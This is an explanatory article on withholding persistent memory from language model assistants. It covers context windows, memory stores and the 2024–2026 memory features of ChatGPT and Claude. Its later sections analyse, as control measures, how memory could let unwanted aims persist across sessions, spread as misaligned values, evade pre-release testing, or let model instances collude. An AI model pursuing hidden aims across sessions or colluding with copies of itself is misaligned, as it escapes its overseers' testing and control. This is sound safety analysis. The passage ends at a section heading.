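# Withholding persistent memory between conversations from language model assistants

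## What an assistant without memory is, and where memory can be kept

A language model assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers written requests with text from a large language model. The model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If an assistant greets a returning user by name or picks up last week's task, other software has stored the relevant information and added it to the model's input. Information carried into later conversations this way is called persistent memory, and the file, database or list that holds it is a memory store.

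Companies have been building memory stores into their assistants since 2024, and whether they should is a question in AI safety as well as in product design. Some people would withhold memory, because an assistant that starts afresh every time has little opportunity to pursue an aim over weeks. Sceptics answer that withholding it wastes users' time and hardly restrains the system. Others would provide memory in a limited form. Much of the disagreement depends on what text a model receives when it answers, and who put it there.

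### What happens in one exchange

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, so a model that has answered a million questions has the same weights it had before the first.

The context window, the text a model can read at one time, does vary. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory, separate from the model's training data, and counts the model's own response as part of it. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Windows have become large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the company's flagship model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000.

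Suppose a user types a greeting and the assistant replies. When she types her next message, the application sends the greeting, the reply and the new message together, and the model processes all three from the beginning. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which developers send requests to Claude, gives an example in which the greeting takes up 12 tokens, the reply takes up 6, and the second request, which repeats both and adds one question, takes up 30. According to the guide, developers can also write the assistant's earlier replies themselves. The model has no separate record of what it wrote, so an invented reply takes the place of a real one.

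Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, a guide for programmers, describes every prompt as starting from "the same blank slate", with the surrounding software resending the whole conversation each time. This is why a chat seems to remember, and why long chats cost more. If each turn adds k tokens, the model must process roughly k·n²/2 input tokens over n turns. Forty turns of 500 tokens require about 400,000, though the conversation itself is only 20,000 tokens long. Providers lower the price by caching, which means reusing calculations on an opening stretch of text that they processed shortly before, but the model's input stays the same.

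Some interfaces let developers avoid resending the earlier conversation. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes a setting that links a new request to the previous response, so that the company's servers supply the earlier text. OpenAI still bills for all of that text as input because the model still has to read it. Anthropic is testing a similar feature, in which its servers store a conversation until five minutes after the last request.

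A session is one conversation, or one run of a task, from its first message until its text is discarded. An assistant is stateless if it keeps no information from one session to the next. (The companies also apply the word to single requests, in the same sense.) A session leaves the model unchanged, and the next one begins with only the text the application sends at its start. A transcript may survive on a server. OpenAI, for example, saves responses for 30 days unless the developer turns saving off. But a saved transcript has no effect on later answers unless it is placed in a context window.

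Under this definition, a user who reopens last month's chat and types another line is continuing the same session, because the application still holds the text and sends it again. Withholding memory between sessions therefore limits an assistant only to the extent that sessions are short. Running one chat forever is difficult because the window eventually fills, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. To handle a full window, both companies offer compaction, in which software summarises the older part of the conversation and carries on from the summary. A compacted session can outlast its window, but it loses whatever the summary left out.

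### Where information can outlast a session

The assistant's provider can keep the store. In ChatGPT's first version of the feature, a tool wrote notes that the application inserted into later conversations, as Willison (2024) found by asking the assistant to print its instructions (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). Claude's current version saves individual topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, so if she mentions on Monday that a deadline has moved, Claude has the new date in Tuesday's conversation. Providers also sell stores to developers. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, that run on Anthropic's infrastructure. By default, each session of such an agent starts with a fresh context, and any state it built up is lost when the session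 ends. A developer can attach a store, which appears to the agent as a folder of text documents that it can read and, if the developer permits, edit.

A developer can also keep the store in her own files or database. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a setup in which the model only requests reads and writes, and the developer's application carries them out. When a user asks for help with a customer's complaint, for example, the model requests a list of the files in a folder of notes, and the application returns their names. The model then requests one of the files, such as the customer service guidelines, the application returns its contents, and the model writes its answer with the guidelines in its context window. To save a note, the model outputs the text, and the application controls whether and where it is saved. Anthropic supplies the format of these requests, and the storage belongs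 entirely to the developer.

Documents that nobody thinks of as memory can also carry information between conversations. Model-written code, emails and support replies routinely become input to later sessions when someone asks for a revision or a summary. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) call this reingestion in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft and academic researchers.

Users can also keep their own notes by asking an assistant for a summary at the end of a session, saving it, and pasting it into the next one. Anthropic relied on this when it replaced an older version of Claude's memory in 2026. Users who found something missing could export the old record and paste it into a chat.

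Information can also persist in a model's weights. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys experimental designs that work this way, some of which update the weights while the model is in use. But changing weights is a different measure from granting or withholding a memory store.

### Three levels at which a company can withhold memory

A company that wanted its assistants to have no persistent memory could act in training, in the consumer product or at the developer interface, and a decision at one level does not determine the others.

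During training, a company could choose not to teach the model when to write notes to a memory store, what to put in them, and when to consult or delete them. Companies publish little about this kind of training. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a related skill that applies within a session. The company trains some Claude models to track the space left in their context window and to keep working on a task until it runs out. Some of the guidance on memory between sessions comes after training, as plain text. When a developer switches on the memory tool, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to view the memory folder before anything else, record progress along the way, and assume that the context might be reset at any moment. A developer could write much the same instruction for a model without special training, though it is harder to say how good that model's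 notes would be.

Companies already withhold memory selectively through product settings. Claude's memory is on by default for individual subscribers and free users. It is off by default for business customers until the account owner turns it on, and organisations with health-privacy, public-sector or custom data-retention agreements cannot have it. Any user can pause the feature, erase what it has saved, or open an incognito chat that adds nothing to it. These settings control only Claude's own memory, so someone whose employer has switched it off can still keep notes in a document and paste them into a conversation.

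A company could offer developers only stateless requests, with no memory tool, attachable memory stores or saved conversations. Developers could still build memory themselves, because they control what each request contains and could include last week's notes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current interfaces have built-in support for memory. OpenAI's has a conversation object that developers can use "across sessions, devices, or jobs", and Anthropic's lets them attach up to eight memory stores to a session.

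### Convenience and sustained goal pursuit

Memory offers an assistant's user the convenience of not repeating herself. It also supports sustained goal pursuit, meaning steps toward one end over many sessions, each building on the last. Anthropic advertised both benefits when it extended Claude's memory from chat to Cowork, its product for delegating tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* promises less re-explaining and more picking up where the user left off. The distinction matters when judging whether to withhold memory, because losing the convenience is merely a nuisance, while sustained goal pursuit is what the proposal is meant to limit.

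Suppose an organiser uses an assistant to plan a two-day conference for 120 people in ten sessions over ten weeks. Each session settles five facts that later sessions need, such as the dates, the budget or the caterer's name.

With no store, the organiser carries the facts. At the start of session two she restates five, at the start of session ten she restates 45, and over the ten sessions she may repeat herself 225 times. That is a ceiling, since she would leave out whatever has no bearing on the day's request. Now give the assistant a single page of notes, which the application places in the context window at the start of each session and which the assistant updates at the end. At the end of session five the page might read:

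> The conference is on 14–15 May for 120 people, with a budget of £18,000. The town hall is booked, and the contract arrived on 2 March. Of the six speakers invited, four have accepted and two have not replied. The caterer's quote covers only lunch. The next steps are to chase the two speakers and ask the caterer about dinner.

| Session | Business | What the organiser supplies with no store | What she supplies with the page of notes |
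|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dates, size, budget | The brief | The brief |
| 2 | Choosing a venue | The brief again, and three quotes | Three quotes |
| 5 | Speakers' replies | The brief, the venue, the names of the six people invited, what the letters offered, and the replies | The replies |
| 9 | A speaker withdraws | All of that, the draft programme, and the speaker's name | The speaker's name |
| 10 | Running order for the day | Every earlier decision that affects it | A request, and any corrections to the notes |

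So far, the benefit of memory is convenience. An organiser who restates everything can get the same running order in session ten, because the model then has the same facts in its context window. She could also paste in the old transcripts. At 20,000 tokens a session, nine transcripts come to 180,000 tokens, which is well within GPT-6 Astra's window. At OpenAI's list price of $10 per million tokens, that request costs $1.80 before any caching discount, compared with less than a cent for a page of notes.

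The last line of the notes records that two speakers never replied. Because this is in the context window before the organiser types anything, the assistant can draft two reminders without being asked. Without the notes, if she forgot about the speakers after session five, nothing in session six would bring them up. Anthropic recommends this kind of record for software projects that run over many sessions: a log of what is done and what comes next, a checklist that defines the whole job, and an update before each session closes. It also advises marking an item complete only after checking that it works. Here, that means writing "booked" only when the contract arrives, because a wrong entry would pass into every later session until someone corrected it.

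How far the assistant carries the plan depends on who starts the sessions and what the assistant may do in them. In the table the organiser opens every session, so she can drop the project by not opening the next. Suppose instead that a scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds a model text and runs its tools, starts a session each Monday and lets the assistant send email. With the page of notes, the assistant might send invitations and reminders and make bookings for weeks without any input from the organiser. With no store, each Monday's session would begin from the same fixed instruction and no record of the previous one, and the assistant might well invite the same six speakers again. If it had access to her mailbox, it could find last week's invitations in the sent mail.

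## How commercial assistants gained memory, 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT and Claude now keep notes on individual users unless they opt out. At the start of 2024, the only thing ChatGPT carried from one chat to the next was custom instructions, a text users wrote to describe themselves and how they wanted the assistant to answer. By June 2026, the application was writing and revising profiles of users in the background, whether or not they had asked it to remember anything.

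OpenAI went through three memory designs. Each left more of the choice of what to keep to the software instead of the user, and the record became more useful but harder to inspect.

### Saved notes, 2024

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI announced a test of memory for a small portion of its free and paying users. The test used the note-writing tool described earlier, which OpenAI had named "bio" and Willison (2024) called "delightfully simple". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and when she later asks for help with a birthday card, the assistant suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

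The user could ask the model to save a note, or the model could save a detail unprompted. Unprompted saving worked less well than OpenAI had implied when it announced the feature. In *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of its latest design, OpenAI conceded that the saved notes had relied on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip. It compared the result to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

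Users could read every note in their settings, delete one or all of them, or switch the feature off. Notes were stored separately from chats, so deleting a conversation did not delete the notes the model had made from it. OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from recording sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked it to. OpenAI dates the launch to April 2024, after a test, and by 5 September the feature had reached free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts. In response to feedback from the test, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice so that users could see when their notes changed.

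Notes stayed as the model first wrote them, so "Going to Singapore in July" was still on the list in September. Notes could also contradict each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's example of a list that holds both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Users had to correct the notes themselves, and few people go back to tidy a list they made in passing.

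### All past chats, 2025

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations as well as her saved notes. ChatGPT now had separate settings for saved notes and for "chat history", meaning whatever the application gathered from old conversations. Paid accounts got chat history first. Free users followed from 3 June (Willison, 2025) with a lighter version that OpenAI described as providing short-term continuity.

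A saved note stayed until the user deleted it, while details from past chats could change as the software updated its selection of what was helpful. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* therefore advised people to use saved notes for anything they always wanted remembered. An organiser who had mentioned an £18,000 budget in one chat could not rely on the assistant to recall it in a chat the next month unless she had asked it to save the figure.

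Users also had a harder time inspecting what the assistant remembered. They could open the list of saved notes, but OpenAI suggested they ask the assistant what else it knew about them. The company explained little at the time about how the memory worked, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT* criticized the company for not making clear how the new memory differed from the old. OpenAI explained more fourteen months later, when it said the 2025 update had been the first version of "dreaming", its name for a background process that reads a user's chat history and picks out what to carry forward.

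### Dreaming, 2026

Memory synthesis is the general term for using software to summarize past conversations for later use. OpenAI says it kept the saved notes alongside its first version because that version was never good enough to work alone. Dreaming V3, which OpenAI released on 4 June 2026, was meant to work without the notes.

In rough outline, a process goes through many of the user's conversations without any action from her, possibly while she is away, and writes up what it finds. It revises the write-up as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. When she next asks a question, ChatGPT looks for relevant context only if that is likely to improve the answer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and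 travel, instead of the old bullet points.

How the process decides what matters is not public. Chaudhary's blog post *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up* describes numerical links between related facts and processing during idle periods. That may be right, but OpenAI's own announcement describes only a background process that learns from many conversations.

The material ChatGPT can draw on has also grown. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, the sources can include past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files uploaded to the user's library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. There is no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference through chat history.

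OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with a diver who asks what she would need to buy to get automatic flash metering underwater. Without memory, the assistant gives her a general shopping list and tells her that the camera, housing and flash must match, which leaves her to check the combinations. With memory, it starts from the camera, housing and two flash models she has discussed before, names one trigger to buy, and warns that it probably won't work with both flashes. This saves her only a little effort, since she could have typed the four product names into her question.

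Memory is harder to replace by typing in another of OpenAI's examples, in which a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. The assistant with memory plans around wildlife photography, specifies a hotel with strong air conditioning, and avoids food halls on the first night because the user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. She could restate all of that, but only if she realised that her views on seating were relevant. Section one's count of restated facts assumes that the user knows which facts to restate, and with preferences she often doesn't.

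### What a user can see and remove

The new design gives users a memory summary, a page where they can read the main points of what ChatGPT remembers, correct them, or say which subjects it should leave alone. The summary does not show everything ChatGPT has stored. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* made this its main criticism, since a record is harder to check when users cannot see all of it. OpenAI confirms that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or from sources the page does not list individually. A "Sources" panel under an answer can show which chat, file or email contributed to it, but this may also be incomplete.

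Removing a fact takes several steps. The "Don't mention this again" button reduces future references to a subject but does not delete the underlying material. To remove a saved memory, a user has to delete both the note and the chat in which she first shared the information, then check the memory summary, her other chats (including archived ones), her uploaded files and any connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days.

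Switching memory off also leaves past chats in the account, and ChatGPT may build a new record from them if the user turns memory on again. Even with memory off, OpenAI reserves what it calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. The setting determines whether software reads the stored transcripts, so a company that withheld memory but kept the transcripts could change the setting later.

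### OpenAI's scores for the three designs

OpenAI tested each design on whether the assistant used facts the user had given it, followed her preferences (a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones), and answered correctly when the passing of time had changed the right answer. The Decoder reported most of the results, but the 2025 figure for preferences comes from Chaudhary, and the 2024 figure for staying current comes only from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*.

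| OpenAI's test | 2024: saved notes | 2025: saved notes and first version of dreaming | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current over time | 9.4% (AI Tool Briefing only) | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The 9.4% is somewhat doubtful because its source, AI Tool Briefing, is careless. It also claims that OpenAI published no 2025 figure for this test, which The Decoder and Chaudhary both contradict, and that memory had been a paid feature since 2024, although free users got saved notes in September of that year. Still, a very low score would not be surprising for a list that nobody updates.

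The rest of the table shows steady improvement on the company's own tests, with no outside replication among these reports. The 2026 design still misses about one factual question in six, one time-sensitive question in four, and nearly three preference questions in ten. The percentages don't distinguish answers that leave out a fact from answers that use a wrong one. A user can fix an omission by restating the fact, but a wrong fact can lead to recommendations for the wrong city. In OpenAI's own illustration of a stale memory, a user at home in California asks for takeaway and gets a list of places open at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore.

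For the question of withholding memory, the more serious limitation is that OpenAI compared its three designs only with one another. It did not include an assistant with no memory whose user restates the relevant facts, which is the situation withholding would create. The scores therefore show that the 2026 design does much better than the 2024 one, but not how much better off its users are than people who keep their own notes.

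### Claude, Gemini and moving memories between rivals

Google gave Gemini a similar ability to recall past conversations in February 2025, two months before OpenAI's update, according to Maginative's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember Your Past Conversations*. AI Tool Briefing reported that by mid-2026 Gemini's personalisation was drawing on a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, for personal but not business accounts. If so, Google's profile of a user depends less on what they tell the chatbot than on data its other products already hold.

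Anthropic offered Claude's memory to paying subscribers first and opened it to free users on 2 March 2026. The current version is on by default for individuals but not for business customers. It saves individual topics during a chat, and in that respect is closer to ChatGPT's 2024 notes than to ChatGPT's dreaming.

On the same day, Anthropic released a tool for importing memories from a competitor's assistant. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) explains that the tool is a prompt, which the user copies from Anthropic's site and pastes into ChatGPT or another assistant. That assistant lists what it has stored about her, and she copies the list into Claude.

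Willison (2026) published part of the prompt, which instructs the other assistant to list each entry with the date it saved the entry, in the user's own words where possible. The list should cover her instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects and goals, the tools and programming languages she uses, and her corrections to the assistant's behaviour. The other assistant must not summarise, group or omit anything, and must confirm at the end whether the set is complete.

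Anthropic needed no cooperation from OpenAI for this. The memory is stored as text, which the assistant can write out when a user asks and any other model can read. The method works best for a list of saved notes, which is finite and has discrete entries. It may work less well for dreaming, because OpenAI's profile changes over time and the company says users can see only part of it. If a user asks for every entry, the assistant may give a reasonable selection and confidently say it is complete. Even a partial export spares the user most of the work of starting again.

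### Where companies held memory back

Companies have left memory out in some cases, and the reasons they attached were mostly legal or financial.

In April 2025 OpenAI released its chat history feature to Plus and Pro subscribers everywhere except the United Kingdom, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where it needed further regulatory review, according to Maginative. Enterprise and education customers got it a few weeks later. Users who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out.

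Hospitals and other regulated customers have a stricter default. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, the 2026 memory design is off until an administrator makes it available. The agreement that US health-privacy law requires between a provider and its contractors does not cover it, so OpenAI tells staff not to enter patient information when using it. Those who switch it on can limit it to a single project, so that chats in the project can refer to one another but chats outside the project cannot refer to them.

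The computing that memory requires explains much of the gap between free and paying users. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had only just become able to offer free users a version of dreaming that met its standard and was practical to run, because it had cut the computing needed to serve them about fivefold. It planned to use some of the freed computing to increase memory capacity for subscribers.

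Finally, users can open a temporary chat when they want a conversation to leave no trace in memory. In 2024 these chats neither used nor created memories, and Thurrott still described them that way in June 2026. By October OpenAI had changed the rule. The user decides at the start whether a temporary chat may use existing memories, but the chat cannot add new ones. If she saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat and may feed her profile. OpenAI has a similar rule for locked chats. While locked, they can read from memory but do not contribute to the personalisation of other chats.

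Regulation, health-privacy contracts, computing costs and users' wishes for privacy account for these restrictions. Limiting what an assistant can pursue on its own is not among the reasons given, and the restrictions suit that purpose poorly because they depend on the user's country, employer or subscription. Restrictions meant to address long-running goals would more likely depend on what the assistant can do without a person present, and there would be little reason to treat a Swiss subscriber differently from an American one.

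### Why companies added memory, and what users dislike

The companies say they added memory mainly because it is useful. When OpenAI announced the feature in 2024, it promised to save people from repeating themselves. On the day of the April 2025 release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "ai systems that get to know you over your life", in a post reproduced in Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*. By 2026 the company was also saying that memory would help ChatGPT help people "accomplish meaningful goals over time", especially in complex, long-running projects. Those goals are the user's, and in an ordinary chat she still has to start each conversation. But OpenAI is advertising continuity over months, which is what people who would withhold memory worry about.

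Memory also makes users less likely to leave. AI Tool Briefing argues that someone with six months of accumulated context in ChatGPT will not casually switch to a rival's slightly better model, because they would have to rebuild that context. The argument is not based on measurements, but at least one user has given a similar reason for staying. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that saved notes were a big part of why they had stayed with ChatGPT instead of moving to Claude.

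In March 2026, Anthropic wanted people to switch to its assistant. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that the company was seeing what it called "unprecedented demand" from new users and was trying to keep them. Free memory matched what ChatGPT already gave its free users, and the import tool made switching easier. A company that withheld memory on its own would give up both advantages while its competitors kept them. The available evidence doesn't show how many users it would lose, but Anthropic evidently thought the number was large enough to justify building a feature.

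The complaints are mostly about control and accuracy. In *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan who had used ChatGPT daily for over a year described the old saved notes as a notebook they controlled, where they could see everything and rely on the assistant to use it. Now, the subscriber wrote, the system decided what was important and got it wrong. The user in the other forum thread had treated saved notes as a simple way to configure the assistant, so for them, a summary that rewrites itself meant their settings changed without their input. OpenAI lets people return to the older system where that option is available.

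Forum posts come from people who care enough to write them, so they are a poor guide to how common the complaint is. They do show a conflict between two things users want, a record that stays current and one they can trust. The 2024 notes went stale because the software never changed them without the user, which is also why heavy users trusted them. Dreaming keeps the record current by letting software rewrite it, so the user no longer knows exactly what it contains.

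Inferred memories cause a different kind of discomfort. A person who asks ChatGPT to remember a peanut allergy has chosen to share it. Chaudhary contrasts this with a profile that includes a chronic illness inferred from a run of questions, which the user never mentioned and may not have. The help page from October 2026 warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it, and recommends a non-personalised temporary chat for anything she wants kept out. She therefore has to recognise that a conversation will be sensitive before it starts, because she cannot change the choice once the chat is under way.

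## The view that withholding memory limits the pursuit of long goals

The safety case for withholding memory is that an assistant without it could still do harm within an hour, but harm that takes weeks of connected steps should be much harder. The organiser's Monday sessions build on one another only if the assistant has its page of notes, and people who would withhold memory expect the same to hold for aims that nobody gave the assistant. An aim here means any result that a session's output tends toward, whether a user set it, training instilled it or an odd input triggered it.

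### What a plan has to carry

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. A woman may want to visit her sister on Saturday and also want to finish her accounts, without having planned to do either. Once she decides on the visit, she stops weighing the options unless something changes, works out how to get there, and turns down invitations that clash. Bratman thought people need such commitments because they have little time to deliberate and because what they do today has to fit with what they will do next month. He also described plans as partial. The woman can decide on the visit now and choose a train later, but that choice has to start from her earlier decision.

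All of this assumes that on Friday she still remembers Tuesday's decision. If she forgot it overnight, she would weigh the visit against the accounts again and might choose differently, and she would have no reason to look up trains. An assistant without persistent memory is in that position at the start of every session. It may reason well about the conference, but nothing in its context window shows that the venue is settled or that the caterer is the next to contact.

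People who cannot form new memories illustrate the problem. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison formed almost no lasting memories of events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he would do the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them, and reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. Milner also reported that he kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by working at it continuously. Soon after she changed the subject, he had forgotten both the number and that she had given him one.

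But Molaison kept his intelligence and much of what he had learned before the operation. Over three days he even got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember having tried it before. So his case supports a fairly narrow claim. Without new memories, he could not keep track of any project that outlasted his attention, but he kept his older habits and preferences. A language model likewise keeps what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, when a session ends.

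Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make a similar argument about AI systems. They divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for one outcome over another) and intelligence. A preference is arbitrary in that the system could equally have had the opposite one. A goal-directed system therefore needs "a persistent state to keep track of that choice", since otherwise its preference could change from one day to the next. They also argue that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one would be enough to reduce most risks of losing control.

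Pursuing a goal across conversations requires some persistent state, but a memory store is only one kind. The model's weights also persist, as does a standing instruction that a scaffold sends at the start of every session, and either could hold the choice of goal. Neither can hold what happened last week, because both stay the same between sessions. The argument that withholding memory limits long goals is therefore strong for tracking a plan's progress but weak for keeping its aim.

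Natangelo (2025), a critic of stateless models, describes them in much the same way. His conceptual paper, *The Narrative Continuity Test*, sets out what an AI system would need to remain the same interlocutor over time. One requirement, close to Bratman's idea of commitment, is that an objective should keep its priority until someone completes it, revises it or lets it expire. Natangelo writes that language models instead rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt. He considers this a defect, partly because the lost objectives include accuracy and safety, and users can then talk a model out of them.

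In his main example, a model correctly says that vaccines do not cause autism, then wavers three turns later in the same conversation when the user disagrees. The earlier answer was still in the context window, so a memory store would not obviously have helped. Still, his complaint points to a drawback of the proposal, which is that ending a session discards the user's plan and any useful corrections along with any unwanted aim that had appeared.

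### A stray aim over four sessions

A small calculation shows how much a store might matter. Suppose an unwanted aim turns up by chance in 1% of sessions, and that it does damage only if four sessions in a row pursue it. If the sessions are independent, the chance that a given run of four carries it through is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or once in 100 million tries. Now give the assistant a store, and suppose that a session with the aim always writes it down and the next session always takes it up. The aim has to arise by chance only in the first session, so the figure is 0.01, or once in 100. The store has made the outcome a million times more likely.

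The gap stays large even if sessions pass on the aim unreliably. If each later session takes up the aim only half the time, the chance of getting through four sessions is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 800.

The difference grows in absolute terms over a longer period. If a scaffold starts an assistant once a week for a year and the memory store is perfectly reliable, the aim has to arise at least once in the first 49 weeks to leave room for four sessions. The chance of that is about 39%. Without a store, the aim has to arise separately in four consecutive sessions, and the chance of that happening at some point in the year is about one in two million.

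Even the figure of one in two million probably overstates the stateless assistant's ability to pursue the aim. Any four consecutive sessions with the same aim count as a success, although the second session would not know what the first had done. Repeating the first step four times would usually not amount to carrying out a plan.

### Aims that come from the weights

The figure of one in 100 million assumes that sessions are independent, but there is good reason to doubt this, because every session runs on the same weights. If a certain kind of request brings out the aim, a user who makes that request every week will bring it out every week, with or without a memory store.

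Suppose the aim still appears in 1% of sessions overall, but is concentrated among certain users whose requests happen to prompt it. Each user has a chance r of seeing it in a session, and r stays the same from one session to the next. The chance of seeing it in four sessions in a row is then the average of r⁴ across users. That average is never smaller than the fourth power of the average rate, so clustering can only raise the chance.

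| Where the 1% comes from | Four in a row, no store | Four in a row, reliable store | Increase due to the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user has a 1% chance per session | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 times |
| One user in 10 has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 times |
| One user in 50 has a 50% chance, the rest none | 1 in 800 | 1 in 100 | 8 times |
| One user in 100 sees it every time, the rest never | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None |

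A tester who sampled sessions at random would find the same 1% rate in all four rows. To tell the rows apart, she would have to run the same user's requests repeatedly and see whether the aim came back. If the model has the aim in every session with every user, the memory store again does not make the aim more common.

Only testing can show which row is closest to the truth, and the answer probably differs between aims. Scaffolded agents seem more likely than models in ordinary chats to fall toward the bottom of the table. The organiser's Monday session opens with the same instruction each week, so if that wording brings out an aim at all, it may well do so every time. An aim that depends on the random choices a model makes as it generates text belongs nearer the top.

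Without memory, a model can have the same aim in every session and still be unable to make progress on it if the steps use earlier results, such as obtaining a password in one session and using it in the next. The weights can give the model the same intention each time, but not the password. Withholding memory would do little to limit aims that don't depend on earlier results. If a model slightly favours one company's products in every session, for example, each recommendation has its effect separately, and the effects add up across millions of users.

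The view is strongest for aims that are rare or that depend on earlier results, and much weaker for a steady bias.

### Testing the state in which a session starts

Withholding memory also makes an assistant easier to test before release. A stateless session always starts from the same weights and instructions, so a company can test exactly that combination. If testers run 300 sessions and see no sign of an aim, they can be about 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 1% of sessions like those, because an aim with a 1% rate would escape 300 runs only about one time in 20. If sessions were independent, the same result would also put the chance of the aim appearing in four sessions in a row below one in 100 million, even though nobody had tested four sessions in sequence.

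With memory, the session a user gets is no longer the one the company tested. Just 20 possible notes, each present or absent, produce 1,048,576 starting states. OpenAI's background process writes a different profile for every user and keeps revising it, so most of the starting states did not exist when the model was tested.

Sampling profiles the way testers sample requests may not be enough. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how a rare bad disposition could spread from session to session through stored notes. The change might appear only after many updates over a deployment far larger than the company's testing budget. A company could build an artificial memory bank as big as the real one and still not reproduce the long chain of earlier sessions that determined which notes survived.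 Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear concrete examples yet. But the testing problem doesn't depend on this risk being common, because it applies to any behaviour that needs a long history to appear.

Withholding memory also helps after release, because the assistant returns to its tested state at the end of every session. If an assistant has persistent memory, a company that notices something wrong can delete that memory to restore the tested state.

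The fixed starting state is only part of what a model reads. Users can paste in their own notes, and tools bring in more text that no tester has seen. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training and safety tests but leads it to behave differently in ordinary use. A company could test the starting state thoroughly and still miss this, because the change in behaviour depends on what comes after the start.

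The testing argument also conflicts with the calculation of one in 100 million, because testing benefits from sessions that start identically, while the calculation assumes that sessions are independent. Sessions can meet both conditions if an aim arises from the randomness in generating text. But if the identical start itself produces the aim, every session will have it, and testers should find it quickly.

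### Instances without a common record

Many instances of a widely used assistant run at once, all with the same weights. A shared memory store would let one instance continue another's work. For example, if one instance notes that the town hall is free on 14 May, another instance working for the same organiser can use that date when it sends out the programme. Without a shared store, instances have no intended way to pass on work, though an instance that can write to a mailbox or a code repository may have an unintended one.

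The most developed form of this argument is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes meeting the demand for advanced AI with many task-focused services instead of one general agent with its own goals. His argument rests on the rule that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages.

He applies a similar idea to collusion among AI systems that answer questions and check each other's answers. In his account, collusion is harder when there are many participants with different histories and objectives, and when each makes a single decision without seeing most of what the others do. He writes that developers would naturally use fixed, memory-free instances on many separate problems, which produces "history-blind, single-move decisions". This fits the usual reasoning about repeated games, in which one party can reward another for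 past cooperation only if it has some record of it.

Copies of one commercial assistant meet only some of these conditions. Withholding memory removes their shared history, but they still have the same weights, and Drexler lists similarity among the things that help collusion. He considers the worry that very capable systems might infer that others like themselves exist and cooperate without communicating. He replies that they would also infer the existence of specialised critics and competitors unlike themselves, and would see that deception was risky. That reply depends on the diversity he recommends, so it would be less reassuring about a million copies of the same model with nothing else checking them.

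Copies could divide up a job without communicating if it split along lines that each of them could see. An instance that reads in its instructions that it is week three could carry out step three of a plan that every copy would work out in the same way. But it could not adjust to what had happened in earlier weeks. If the town hall had cancelled in week two, the week-three instance would still print the wrong address. Withholding a shared store therefore allows many copies to follow a rigid schedule or push in the same direction, but it is a more serious obstacle to work in which one instance has to build on what another found.

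### Proposals that rely on resets or short episodes

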